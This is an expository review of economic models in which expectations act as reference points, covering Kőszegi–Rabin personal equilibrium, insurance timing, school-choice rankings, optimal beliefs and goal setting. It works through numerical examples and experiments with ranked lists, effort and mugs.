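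Even a strongly loss-averse person may accept the ticket. Kőszegi and Rabin show that someone who already faces much larger risks is close to neutral about a small additional one. She would refuse a small free chance only if she considered it apart from the rest of her finances. To refuse, she must also foresee that accepting will raise her hopes, and people tend to underestimate how quickly their reference points adjust. If the loss feels less bad than the 3 implies, or an unrelated gain soon makes up for it, refusing just costs her $10 on average. For such reasons, Kőszegi and Rabin are more hesitant to use their model to judge welfare than to predict behaviour, and suspect that the right measure of welfare is closer to consumption utility.

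### Buying insurance early or late

The timing of a decision can also change what an agent will pay for insurance. Suppose she has an even chance of losing $100 and can buy full cover for $80. The table shows her utility for each combination of expectation and action, with η = 1, λ = 3 and her current wealth set to zero.

| She expected to | What she does | Consumption utility | Gains | Losses | Total |
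|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insure | Insures | −80 | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| Insure | Goes uninsured | −50 | +40 | −30 | −40 |
| Go uninsured | Goes uninsured | −50 | +25 | −75 | −100 |
| Go uninsured | Insures | −80 | +10 | −120 | −190 |

If she decides late, she cannot expect to insure, because she would not follow through. Having expected to pay $80, she would get a utility of −40 from going uninsured and −80 from insuring. Half the time she would be pleasantly surprised to pay nothing, and half the time she would lose only $20 more than she had expected to pay. If she expects to go uninsured, she will do so, since going uninsured gives her −100 and insuring gives her −190. Going uninsured is therefore her only personal equilibrium.

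If she commits early, her expectation will match whatever she chooses. She compares −80 with −100 and buys the insurance, which leaves her 20 better off than if she had decided late. The commitment has to be binding, because if she could cancel the policy for a full refund just before the risk arose, she would, and since she knows this, she could not expect to be insured.

The same calculation gives the highest premium she will pay. If she expected to pay a premium P, then going uninsured would give her

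−50 + ½P − ½ × 3 × (100 − P) = 2P − 200

Insuring gives her −P, which is at least as good when P is no more than about $66.70, so that is the most she will pay if she decides late. For premiums from $50 up to that limit, going uninsured is also a personal equilibrium, but insuring is the preferred one. If she commits early, she compares −P with −100 and will pay up to $100, the most she could lose. If she expected to lose nothing and both the risk and the insurance come as a surprise, she will pay only up to $50, because she would feel the premium as a loss.

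If she commits early, she may even pay more for insurance than she could lose. Facing a 90% chance of losing $100, she would pay up to $108 to insure against it. The reason is the same as with the free ticket. A 90% chance of losing $100 is equivalent to a certain loss of $100 plus a 10% chance of getting it back, and she would rather not have that chance.

Kőszegi and Rabin stress that both kinds of equilibrium assume the same preferences. Going uninsured after expecting to is worth −100 whether she decides early or late. Timing changes only which alternatives she can compare it with. They also prove that early commitment generally makes people more cautious, in the sense that someone who would choose the less risky of two options when deciding late won't choose the riskier one when deciding early.

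The difference matters most for modest risks. In an example where large gains and losses have less effect per dollar, Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person with about $1 million and an even chance of winning or losing $100. She will pay $48 to avoid the gamble if she decides late and $71 if she commits early. If she also faces an unavoidable risk of gaining or losing up to $100, the amounts fall to about $9 and $29. For a gamble of $500,000, she will pay about $138,500 in both cases.

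Applying the theory requires knowing whether a decision came early enough, but the theory does not specify how quickly reference points adjust. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that insurance on a rental car or a pair of skis is a late decision, while most other insurance choices are early ones. To judge the cases in between, they rely on intuition or on the choice itself. In the example, someone who buys cover at $80 must have committed early. This reasoning is circular if the same purchase is also used as evidence for the theory, so a good test needs a situation where the timing is clear beforehand.

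### Leaving a school off the list

Many school systems assign places using deferred acceptance. Each applicant submits a ranked list of schools, and an algorithm first tries to place her at the first school on her list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who then try the next school on their lists. This repeats until every applicant either has a place or has run out of schools to try. Because places stay provisional until the end, trying an ambitious school first does not reduce an applicant's chances at the next one. If she cares only about where she ends up, she can do no better than to rank the schools in her true order of preference.

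Many applicants instead seem to turn down free money. Some programmes are listed twice, once with a scholarship and once without, and these applicants rank the unfunded version higher or leave out the funded one. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin review field studies in which 19% to 35% of the lists with such programmes contain a choice of this kind. In Hungary, 12–19% of these choices turned out to be costly, with an average loss of $3,000–$3,500.

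Meisner and von Wangenheim explain such lists as early commitments. An applicant gets the school she ranked highest among those that would take her, and her list does not affect which schools those are. By choosing a list, she chooses a lottery over schools, and because she must wait for the result, that lottery becomes her reference point. If she has a safe place at her district school and could apply to an elite one, the elite school is like the free ticket. With η = 1 and λ = 3, she applies only if her chance of admission is at least 50%. She may leave the school off her list to avoid hoping for it, even if she wants the place very much.

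With several schools, she may move a school down instead of dropping it. In one of Meisner and von Wangenheim's examples, three students compete for two schools with one place each. One student values the popular school at 100, the other school at 30 and no place at zero. She knows that her score is low, and she believes that the other two students will rank the schools truthfully. Her possible lists then have these values, with η = 1 throughout:

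| Her list | Chance of popular school | Chance of other school | Total if λ = 2 | Total if λ = 2.5 | Total if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, then other (truthful) | 8.1% | 35.6% | 6.2 | −0.1 | −6.4 |
| Other, then popular | 1.9% | 41.9% | 5.8 | 1.4 | −2.9 |
| Other only | 0% | 41.9% | 5.3 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| Popular only | 8.1% | 0% | 0.7 | −3.1 | −6.8 |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

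She ranks truthfully if λ is 2, drops the popular school if λ is 2.5 and applies nowhere if λ is 3. It is never best for her to drop only the less popular school. Meisner and von Wangenheim prove that, in general, loss aversion never gives an applicant a strict reason to drop a school she likes while listing one she likes better. They also find that she should list the schools she prefers to her first listed choice in reverse order of preference, and the remaining schools in their true order. These results make the theory testable because they rule out most untruthful lists.

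Such lists can change who gets in. Meisner and von Wangenheim describe two students competing for one elite place, both with scores low enough that neither applies. The place stays empty and both attend their district schools, although each would have preferred the elite school. With more students, a place can go to a weaker applicant who is less afraid of disappointment or who overestimates her chances. An official who reads the lists as true preferences would wrongly conclude that the stronger students did not want to attend the elite school.

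Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which submitting a list is itself good news because the applicant previously expected no place. This pleasure raises the value of a free chance. With η = 1 and λ = 3, a 10% chance of something worth 100 is worth +2 instead of −8. An applicant therefore leaves out a school only if λ is greater than 3. The model also treats each school as a separate dimension, so missing a school she expected to attend hurts even if she gets into a better one. She may then put the likelier school first even with a lower λ. If λ is 3 and she has a 50% chance at her favourite school and a certain place at the second, she ranks the second school first unless the favourite is worth at least three times as much.

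### Experiments with ranked lists

Laboratory experiments can replace schools with sums of money, so researchers know which option is better. In an experiment Shengwu Li published in 2017, 72 subjects played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, each subject learned her priority score, from 1 to 10, and then ranked four prizes worth between $0 and $1.25. A computer then went through the group in order of priority and gave each subject the prize she had ranked highest among those still available.

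Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin reanalysed the 720 lists and found that 29% did not have the prizes in order of value. The share of truthful lists fell from 91% among subjects with the highest score to 61% among those with the lowest, and 21% of the lowest scorers put the least valuable prize first. Carelessness about small stakes can't easily explain this, because putting the worst prize first is the most costly error at every score, yet less costly errors were less common. On average, an untruthful list lost the player $0.21, about a third of what players typically earned in a round.

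Meisner and von Wangenheim find that 87.5% of the same lists fit the pattern they derived. That figure includes the 71% of lists that were truthful, which standard theory also predicts. Among the untruthful lists, about 57% fit. This is nearly twice the roughly 30% that random errors would have produced, since only 7 of the 23 possible untruthful lists fit the pattern.

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin estimate a λ of about 2.0, and the data are more than ten million times as likely under that value as under λ = 1. In their model, however, a subject in this experiment deliberately misranks the prizes only if λ exceeds 3, so the average subject has no reason to. The model fits because it also allows for mistakes, which loss aversion makes less harmful and so more common, and because subjects vary. Among the 44 who submitted at least one untruthful list, the estimated average λ is 2.7, with a standard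 deviation of 2.5, so a substantial minority would be above 3.

Li's explanation was instead that people fail to see that truthful ranking is best. When subjects took turns choosing from the remaining prizes, the share of games that departed from the standard prediction fell from 36% to 7%. Either explanation could account for this drop, because taking turns makes the problem easier and also removes the uncertainty that leads to disappointment.

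Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues (2022), in *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, tried to separate them by varying the procedure and the competition. Their 500 subjects faced ten problems with five schools, and each school was worth a sum of money. Some subjects submitted lists in advance, while others decided step by step. In each case, either the students applied to schools or the schools made offers to them. According to the theory, loss aversion gives a student no reason to depart from her true preferences when she responds to offers as they arrive, because she can simply keep the best one. In the other three versions, she may avoid schools that are unlikely to take her.

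The results followed this prediction. In the three versions where the theory predicts avoidance, 33–48% of subjects' decisions departed from the order of value when competition was strongest, compared with 19–22% when it was weakest. When subjects responded to offers, the share stayed between 16% and 19%. Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues had fixed the distribution of loss aversion in advance from earlier estimates, rather than fitting it to these results. But even where loss aversion should have had no effect, 16–22% of decisions departed from the order of value, which they attribute to confusion, noise or other causes.

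Strong competition may also make confusion more harmful. A student who wrongly believes that a school gives its places to students who rank it first will avoid popular schools for reasons unrelated to disappointment. Chen, Katuščák and colleagues (2024) removed this problem in *Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms?* by giving 421 subjects a much simpler choice. Each subject ranked two jobs, one paying €10 and the other €4, and was certain to get one of them. There was a 10% chance that both would be available, in which case the subject got the one she had ranked first. Otherwise only one was available and her ranking made no difference.

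In one group, there was a 50% chance that only the €4 job would be available and a 40% chance that only the €10 job would be. In the other group, these chances were 85% and 5%. Ranking the worse job first increases utility when η(λ − 1), multiplied by the difference between the two chances, exceeds 1. With η = 1, this requires a λ above 11 in the first group but only above 2.25 in the second. If everyone had a λ of 3 and made no mistakes, nobody in the first group and everybody in the second would rank the worse job first, but 3.8% did so in the first group and 7.5% in the second. The difference of 3.7 percentage points is only marginally significant (p = 0.10), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 8.2.

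Chen and colleagues conclude that disappointment aversion is a minor cause of untruthful lists, which made up 14% to 75% of all lists in earlier experiments. Their experiment is the cleanest test of the refusal to hope, and it is strong evidence against the idea that most people would give up a free chance at something better to protect themselves from disappointment. It may understate the effect somewhat, because the ranking mattered only one time in ten. For a subject with η = 1 and λ = 3, ranking the worse job first was worth only about €0.36, which she could easily have overlooked.

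## Beliefs and goals chosen for their effects

In Kőszegi and Rabin's models, a person can change what she expects only by changing what she will do. Other economists drop this restriction and let her hold a false belief if it makes her better off. She may then be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on how the belief would help and harm her.

### Hope, and the cost of acting on it

Macera Parra (2010), in *Essays on Reference-Dependent Preferences*, traces the idea to a 1982 model by George Akerlof and William Dickens. A worker chooses between a safe job and a hazardous one. If she takes the hazardous job, she later decides whether to buy equipment that would greatly reduce her risk of an accident. In the meantime she fears an accident, and she can reduce that fear by persuading herself that the job is safe. But if she persuades herself too well, she will see no reason to buy the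 equipment. When she picks the job, her beliefs are still accurate, and she foresees that she will later distort them and how this could affect her decision about the equipment.

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2003) turn this trade-off into a general theory. At each moment a person enjoys both what she has now and what she expects to have later. Her optimal expectations are the beliefs that maximize the total of this enjoyment over her life, averaged using the true probabilities. She makes decisions with the same beliefs, so she cannot enjoy the thought of being rich next year while saving as if she might be poor. She also cannot believe in something that has no chance of happening, so she can believe she will win the lottery only if she buys a ticket.

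Some optimism is usually worth having because small mistakes do little harm. Someone who saves slightly less than the right amount loses almost nothing, while her pleasure from expecting a better future grows in proportion to her bias. Suppose each percentage point of over-optimism adds 1 unit of enjoyment, and the resulting mistakes subtract 0.1 times the square of the bias. A bias of 1 point then gains her 0.9. The best bias is 5 points, which gains her 2.5, and at 10 points the mistakes cancel the benefit. This is why investors in Brunnermeier and Parker's model overestimate their returns and savers consume too much early in life.

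In this theory, people have no reason to keep their expectations low, because they never feel disappointed. If a belief cannot affect any decision, the ideal belief is that the best outcome is certain. Gollier and Muermann object that people with these beliefs would take more risk than people with accurate beliefs, whereas many households hold no stocks.

*Optimistic versus Pessimistic* (Chen, 2013) cites an experiment by Mayraz that also casts doubt on the idea that the harm from mistakes limits optimism. Subjects predicted an asset's price from a chart of its past prices. Those who stood to gain from a high price predicted higher prices than those who stood to gain from a low one. If the harm from mistakes limited optimism, this bias should have been smaller when accurate predictions paid more, but it was no smaller.

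### Savouring against disappointment

In Gollier and Muermann's model, the drawback of optimism is instead disappointment. The agent knows the true odds of her lottery but adopts a different belief in their place. That belief matters only through the anticipated payoff y, the sure amount she would find as good as the lottery if the belief were true.

If she receives x after anticipating y, her utility is U(x, y), which rises with x and falls with y. Getting exactly what she anticipated gives her U(y, y). Gollier and Muermann assume that this rises with y, so that someone would rather expect and get $6,000 than expect and get $5,000. She chooses y to maximize

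W = k·U(y, y) + Σ pᵢU(xᵢ, y)

The first term is the pleasure of looking forward. Its weight, k, is larger for people who dwell more on the future and for longer waits. The second term is her average utility from the result, calculated with the true probabilities pᵢ. Raising y increases the first term and reduces the second. The larger k is, the higher the payoff she anticipates, up to the best possible one.

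To find out when she will keep her expectations low, Gollier and Muermann look at the case U(x, y) = u(x − ay), with a between 0 and 1. Anticipating one more dollar then feels, afterwards, like receiving a dollars less. At the best y, the benefit of anticipating slightly more just equals the cost:

k(1 − a)u′((1 − a)y) = a·E[u′(x − ay)]

Here u′ is marginal utility and E is the average over the true odds. Gollier and Muermann prove that the anticipated payoff is at or below the lottery's average payoff if two conditions hold:

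- k is no greater than a/(1 − a). With a = ½, this means that she gives looking forward no more weight than the result itself.
- u′ is convex, which means that marginal utility rises faster and faster as outcomes get worse. Most of the utility functions that economists use have this property.

In their numerical example, k = 1, a = ½ and u(z) = −(1 + z)⁻³/3. One of the lotteries pays 5 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. Its average payoff is 0.5, but the best anticipated payoff is only 0.0263. The table compares this with three other levels. Since the lottery has only two payoffs, each level corresponds to one belief about the chance of winning. (All the utilities are negative because u is, and only the differences matter.)

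| Anticipated payoff | Belief about the chance of winning | Looking forward | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.3333 | −0.3002 | −0.6335 |
| 0.0263 | 7.6% | −0.3205 | −0.3123 | −0.6328 |
| 0.0350 | 10% (accurate) | −0.3164 | −0.3165 | −0.6329 |
| 0.5 | 79% | −0.1707 | −0.7113 | −0.8820 |

Most of the gap between 0.5 and 0.0263 comes from ordinary risk aversion rather than pessimism, since even with accurate beliefs she would find this lottery only as good as a sure 0.035. The best possible belief for her treats a 10% chance as a 7.6% chance, which raises her total by only about 0.0001 compared with accurate beliefs. Strong optimism would lower her total by much more than that.

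Kőszegi and Rabin's agent may refuse a free lottery ticket to keep her hopes down when she commits early. Gollier and Muermann's agent can choose her beliefs, so she can accept the ticket and still expect to win nothing, and a better lottery never leaves her worse off. She is still cautious with investments, because looking forward to a high return makes a low one more painful. Under standard assumptions, people who care more about looking forward put less money into risky assets.

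Chen lets the agent choose her belief but keeps Kőszegi and Rabin's gain–loss function, which leads to more extreme results. Suppose success is worth 1 and has a true probability of p, while the agent believes that it is q. Leaving out consumption utility, which the belief cannot affect, her total is

q + ηp(1 − q) − ηλ(1 − p)q

The first term is anticipation, and the others are the gain from succeeding and the loss from failing, compared with what she believed. In Chen's model, η is therefore the weight of gains and losses relative to anticipation. The total changes at a constant rate as q rises, so one of the two extreme beliefs is always best. She should be sure of success if p is above

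P* = (ηλ − 1)/[η(λ − 1)]

and sure of failure if p is below it. With η = ½ and λ = 3, P* is 50%:

| True chance of success | Sure of failure | Accurate belief | Sure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

With η = 1, P* is 100%, and she does best to be sure she will fail unless success is certain. Her beliefs are less extreme in lotteries with many outcomes, where she adjusts her expectation until the true chance of doing at least that well equals P*.

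### Why optimism fades as the result approaches

Whether a belief is worth holding may depend on how soon the result will arrive. Macera Parra models an agent who waits several periods to learn whether she has won a prize, and in each period chooses what to believe about her chances. She gets no news while she waits, so her belief changes only if she chooses to change it. In each period, she gets pleasure in proportion to her current belief, plus a gain if she has raised it since the previous period or a loss if she has lowered it. When she learns the result, she compares it with her last belief.

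Suppose she becomes 10 percentage points more optimistic today. Going back to her old belief tomorrow would hurt, so she will tend to stay more optimistic for the rest of the wait. She enjoys the extra hope in every remaining period, and the downside comes only at the end, when failure disappoints her more and success surprises her less. That downside is the same whenever she becomes more optimistic, but she gets less pleasure from the extra hope when she has less time left to enjoy it.

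Say that full confidence brings her a pleasure of 1 per period compared with no confidence, and that each unit of belief she still holds at the end costs her 4.5. With n periods left, she changes her belief by an amount Δ that satisfies

n + μ′(Δ) = 4.5

The slope μ′ is 1 if she leaves her belief unchanged and becomes steeper the more she lowers it. The slope must be 1.5 with three periods left, 2.5 with two left, and 3.5 with one left, so she lowers her belief in every period, and by more each time.

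Optimism falls throughout the wait only if the final cost is large enough (above 4 in this example), which requires a valuable prize or strong loss aversion. Psychologists have reported a similar decline in optimism among students waiting for exam results. *Dynamic beliefs* (Macera, 2014), the published version of the model, keeps this result but recommends large, infrequent bonuses, whereas the thesis recommends frequent ones because short waits keep workers hopeful.

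The gradual decline depends on every part of the model. If lowering a belief did not hurt, the agent would be fully optimistic until the last period and then fully pessimistic. Kőszegi and Rabin's original theory rules out this last-minute pessimism because its reference point lags behind the belief. If hope gave her no pleasure, she would have no reason to start with high expectations and then suffer as she lowers them. If she will never learn the result, as with money left to future generations, she has no disappointment to fear, so she is either fully optimistic throughout or becomes more optimistic over time.

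### Goals that make shirking hurt

High expectations can also help people do things that they would otherwise put off. Suvorov and van de Ven (2008), in *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism*, consider a task that takes effort now and brings a reward later. The agent has a present bias, meaning she multiplies all future utility by a number β (beta) below 1. Suppose the effort lowers her utility by 60, the reward raises it by 100, and β = 0.5. A day ahead, she values the effort at −30 and the reward at 50, so the task looks worthwhile. When the time comes, the effort counts as the full −60 while the reward still counts as only 50, so she would rather not do it.

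A goal can change her mind as follows:

1. She sets herself the goal of doing the task, and comes to expect both the effort and the reward.
2. When the moment arrives, she is tempted to shirk.
3. If she shirks, she gains the effort she had expected to spend but loses the reward she had expected to get, and the loss counts for more.
4. If this loss outweighs the temptation, she does the task, and her expectation turns out to be correct.

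With η = 1 and λ = 3, her utility at the moment of choice is:

| She expected to | What she does | Direct utility | Gains | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Works | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Work | Shirks | 0 | +60 | −150 | −90 |
| Shirk | Shirks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shirk | Works | −10 | +50 | −180 | −140 |

Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so both are personal equilibria. Ahead of time she prefers the one in which she works, and she can bring it about by setting the goal. The shoe shopper also chose between self-fulfilling plans, but she would have been just as happy with her choice in the store. Here the person setting the goal wants something different when she has to carry it out, and the threat of a loss makes her do what she wanted earlier. Reaching the goal produces no gain or loss, so motivating herself this way does not itself make her worse off.

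The goal works only if she believes that she will meet it. Suppose her present bias is stronger, with β = 0.2. If she expected to work, working would give her −40 and shirking would give her zero, because a reward that feels so distant is not much of a loss. She would shirk, and since she knows this, she never really expects the reward and has nothing to lose. In general, if the effort costs c and the reward is worth v, a goal of working is believable only when

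β ≥ (c/v) × (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ)

In the example, β must be at least 0.3. Greater loss aversion lowers this minimum, and Suvorov and van de Ven suggest that people may be loss-averse partly because loss aversion helps with self-control.

The same mechanism can also keep her from working. With these numbers, if she expects to shirk, she will, even without present bias (β = 1). Working unexpectedly would bring her 40 in direct utility and a gain of 100, but also a loss of 180 for the unplanned effort, for a total of −40, while shirking gives her zero. She would do the task if gains and losses did not matter to her, or if she expected to do it. Someone who lowers her expectations to protect herself from disappointment runs this risk, because expecting nothing removes the loss that would have made her work.

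When a goal is not enough, a treat can help. With β = 0.28, the agent narrowly prefers to shirk, for a payoff of −24 rather than −32. Suppose she promises herself a good bottle of wine if she finishes. The wine gives her 16 in pleasure now and costs her about 28.6 later, which she discounts to 8. Its net value is therefore 8, just enough to make up the difference. The promise also requires her to refuse the wine if she hasn't earned it. If she did not expect the wine, the pleasure (16, plus an equal gain from the surprise) would only match the cost (8, plus a loss of 24), so she has no reason to cheat. Suvorov and van de Ven conclude that an effective treat must be one she would normally consider too extravagant.

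Goals lower her utility when she doesn't know how hard the task will be. Suppose the effort is equally likely to reduce her utility by 60 or by 150, and she finds out which just before she would start. Working only when the reduction is 60 would bring her 20 on average in direct utility. But under this plan she is never sure whether she will work, and the resulting gains and losses reduce her utility by 80. She does better by planning never to work, even though the task is worth doing half the time. With other effort levels, she may do best by planning always to work, even when the effort outweighs the reward.

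Koch and Nafziger (2011), in *Goals and Psychological Accounting*, use the same idea to explain how broad a goal should be. A student who aims to study for eight hours on Monday faces a loss if she stops early. If her goal is forty hours for the week, she can stop early on Monday and tell herself she will make up the time on Friday. Narrow goals prevent this excuse, which could be why some taxi drivers set a daily income target even though a weekly one would let them work longer on better days.

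But a broad goal allows good luck to offset bad. Koch and Nafziger illustrate this with a gamble that wins $200 or loses $100 with equal probability, for someone who weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains. Judged alone, the gamble is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25. Two such gambles judged together are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25. Koch and Nafziger therefore predict that people with routine work will set daily goals, while writers and researchers, whose results are less predictable, will set monthly ones.

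### Goals that people keep missing

People often miss their goals, which should be rare if they could only set goals they believed they would meet. Young (2024), in *Expectations or rational expectations*, cites a survey by Markle and colleagues in which only 25% of marathon runners achieved the time they had aimed for. In a study by Clark and colleagues, 47% of students completed fewer practice exams than they had planned, although the number was entirely up to them.

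Young explains this with a planner who sets the goal and a doer who does the work. They may be a manager and an employee, or two sides of one person. The doer's effort, e, is the probability that a project worth v will succeed. Both care about success, but an effort that costs the planner C(e) costs the doer C(e)/β. The planner announces a goal, g, and the doer comes to expect success with probability g, whether or not that is accurate. If the project fails, the doer suffers a loss of L × v, weighted by g. More effort makes this loss less likely, so the doer works up to the point where

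C′(e) = βv(1 + Lg)

The planner would like effort to reach the point where C′(e) = v. A goal of g = (1 − β)/(βL) achieves this exactly, as long as it is not above 1. If β is less than 1/(1 + L), even the maximum goal is too weak. For example, suppose that v = 100, L = 2 and C′(e) = 100e/(1 − e). The planner then wants an effort of 50%, and the best goals are:

| β | Best goal | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|
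| 0.25 | 100% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 50% |

The doer meets the goal exactly only at β = 0.5. The planner sets a goal that the doer will miss when she is more reluctant to work, and one that she will exceed when she needs little encouragement. At β = 0.4, the doer always falls short of the goal but puts in exactly the effort the planner wanted. A goal she would meet exactly would be about 43%, and she would then work only that hard. Missing a goal therefore doesn't prove that the goal was a mistake, and Young uses this to question the common advice that goals should be achievable.

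This result depends on output being partly random. If effort always led to the same output, the planner could use an accurate goal to obtain any effort that an inaccurate one could. When success is uncertain, a doer with an accurate goal expects to fail some of the time, which softens the loss that is supposed to motivate her. The planner compensates by exaggerating the goal. In Young's basic model, the planner does not care about the doer's disappointment, which suits a manager better than a person setting her own goals. Young therefore also analyses a version in which the planner does care.

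### Believing what one has chosen to believe

The main objection to these theories is that people cannot simply decide what to believe. Gollier and Muermann's agent has to know the true odds to work out which belief will serve her best, and then believe something else. If she remembers why she puts her chance at 7.6%, she has good reason to return to the true 10%. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, agree that people can manipulate their own beliefs only if they are not too aware of doing so. Suvorov and van de Ven, and Koch and Nafziger, avoid the problem by requiring every goal to be an accurate forecast.

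One reply is that nobody makes the choice consciously. Macera Parra and Chen both attribute it to the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes. Brunnermeier and Parker mention selective memory, and parents who tell their children they are special. If the choice is unconscious, the agent no longer has to knowingly hold two contradictory beliefs. But there is then less reason to think that her beliefs will be the best ones for her. A conscious agent could calculate the ideal compromise, while a habit of remembering successes would make her optimistic even when pessimism would serve her better.

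Bénabou and Tirole describe in more detail how people could come to hold such beliefs. Someone who receives bad news can avoid thinking about it, interpret it favorably or forget it, and later she will lack the information she needs to correct herself. This can work even if she knows she does it. Suppose bad news arrives half the time and she forgets it half the time. When she remembers no bad news, she can work out that there is a one-in-three chance she has forgotten some. If she has, her belief that things are probably fine is too hopeful.

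However, the habit also means that when the news was good, she is only two-thirds sure of it. Her beliefs are right on average. Three-quarters of the time she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that all is well, and the rest of the time she knows that it is not, which averages out to the true 50%. A person who understands her own habits can therefore distort her beliefs on particular occasions, but she cannot make herself more hopeful or more pessimistic on average. To do that, she would have to be unaware of the habit or underestimate it.

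Bénabou and Tirole mostly review evidence of optimism. People tend to accept good news and discount bad news, and intelligence does not reliably protect them from this. In studies by Kahan and colleagues, subjects who did best on tests of careful reasoning were more prone than others to self-serving conclusions about divisive topics such as climate change. Bénabou and Tirole also describe a "defensive pessimism", in which an athlete puts her past wins down to luck so that she will train harder. But she does this to perform better, not to spare herself disappointment. Selective attention therefore explains comforting hopes more easily than it explains pessimism adopted as protection against disappointment.

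If the agent is divided into a planner, who chooses the expectation, and a doer, who holds it, nobody has to deceive herself. This is plausible for a manager and a new employee. But an employee who misses her target every quarter has good reason to stop expecting to meet it, and the target would then stop motivating her. Young argues that the gap will last because the goal remains the best one for the planner. That explains why the planner keeps setting the goal, but not why the doer keeps expecting to meet it, which is even harder to explain when the planner and the doer are the same person.

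However, a goal may not have to be a belief. A marathon runner can aim for 4:00, forecast 4:10 and still be disappointed with 4:05, without having deceived herself. Her reference point is her aspiration level, which differs from her forecast. This is possible only if reference points do not always follow expectations.

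## Whether people's reference points follow expectations, and whether people manage them

An expectation can change how an outcome feels only if it becomes the reference point. If a person judges outcomes against the status quo, or against a goal she doubts she will reach, expecting less will not make any outcome feel better. Economists have tested whether expectations become reference points mainly by changing what people expect and then observing how hard they work or which goods they keep. Psychologists have done most of the research on whether people try to expect less.

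### Working for an uncertain wage

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, paid students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, a dull and useless task. Each correct table added 20 cents to a student's earnings, and she could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, she chose one of two sealed envelopes, one promising her accumulated earnings and the other a fixed sum. She opened her envelope only after she stopped working. The fixed sum was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

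In standard theory the fixed sum has no effect on effort, because working longer pays off only if the student has drawn the other card. The fixed sum doesn't change the status quo either. But suppose she compares what she gets with what she might have got. While her earnings are below the fixed sum, completing another table reduces the loss she will feel if she receives her earnings instead of the fixed sum. Once her earnings are above it, another table increases the loss she will feel if she receives the fixed sum. With η = 1 and λ = 2, another table is worth 15 cents below the fixed sum and 5 cents above it, compared with 10 cents if gains and losses did not matter.

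Students with the €7 fixed sum stopped at €9.22 on average, 25% more than the €7.37 average for those with the €3 sum (p = 0.015). Many stopped at exactly the fixed sum. In the €3 group, 15% stopped at €3, compared with 1.7% of the €7 group. In the €7 group, 16.7% stopped at €7, compared with 3.3% of the €3 group. Someone in the €7 group who stops at exactly €7 will get €7 whichever card she has drawn, so she can't be disappointed. This is expectation management through action, as in a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium. But most students in the €3 group worked past €3. With η = 1 and λ = 3 nobody would, because another table would then be worth nothing.

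Abeler and colleagues also tested whether students stopped at €3 only because they had seen that number so often. They gave 60 more students cards that read "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros". Neither card mentioned €3, but stopping there still ruled out disappointment because both cards would then pay €8, and 13.3% of the students did so. Another 60 students had one card that promised their earnings and one that promised their earnings plus €3. They saw "3 euros" as often as students in the original experiment had, but stopping at €3 could not rule out a possible loss, and only 3.3% stopped there. Students who showed more loss aversion in a separate set of gambles also stopped closer to the fixed sum.

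The effect on average effort has been harder to reproduce. In 2016, Camerer and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 318 subjects. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, reports that their effect was 36% of the original size and not statistically significant (p = 0.160). Heffetz also repeats a concern that the students did not know chance had determined their fixed sum, so those who saw €7 may have taken it as a hint about how much work was normal. That could have raised average effort, but it does not easily explain why students stopped at €3 when neither card mentioned that amount.

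Gneezy, Goette, Sprenger and Zimmermann (2017) largely removed this problem in three of their nine treatments. All subjects in these treatments knew that they might receive $0 or $14 instead of their earnings, and the treatments differed only in the chance of $14, which was one, two or three in eight. If people choose their preferred personal equilibrium, or if their choice sets their reference point, effort should rise with the chance of $14. Instead, it fell sharply between the first treatment and the second, then recovered in the third to slightly above its first level. In the treatments with a single fixed sum, subjects worked less when it was $3 than when it was $7, as in Bonn, but they worked about as much when it was $0 or $14 as when it was $7.

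Heffetz knows of no model that explains this pattern. The pattern is also evidence against standard theory, in which the odds should not matter. Personal equilibrium without a rule for selecting among plans is compatible with the results, but only because it allows a range of self-fulfilling effort levels at any given odds, so effort may rise, fall or stay the same as the odds change.

### Keeping a mug or trading it

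People who receive an object often refuse to trade it for another of similar value. Economists call this the endowment effect. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, it arises because owners expect to keep what they have, so it should weaken when they expect to be able to trade.

Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster tested whether reference points follow expectations in 2011. They gave each of 45 subjects a mug and flipped a coin in front of them to set their chance of being allowed to exchange it for a pen at 10% or 90%. Of those with a 10% chance, 77% chose to keep the mug, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance.

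This difference of 34 percentage points supports the idea that expectations set the reference point, but it is surprisingly large. Heffetz calculates that, with η = 1 and λ = 3, an owner's preferred personal equilibrium is to keep the mug if it is worth at least half as much to her as the pen when the chance of trading is 10%, and at least two-thirds as much when the chance is 90%. The odds should therefore change the choices only of people whose valuations fall between a half and two-thirds, and it seems unlikely that a third of the subjects were in that range. An earlier version with 63 subjects, who did not know that their odds were random, had the opposite result, with 38% keeping the mug when trade was unlikely and 71% when it was likely. Ericson and Fuster suspected that subjects had taken their odds as a clue to the mug's value.

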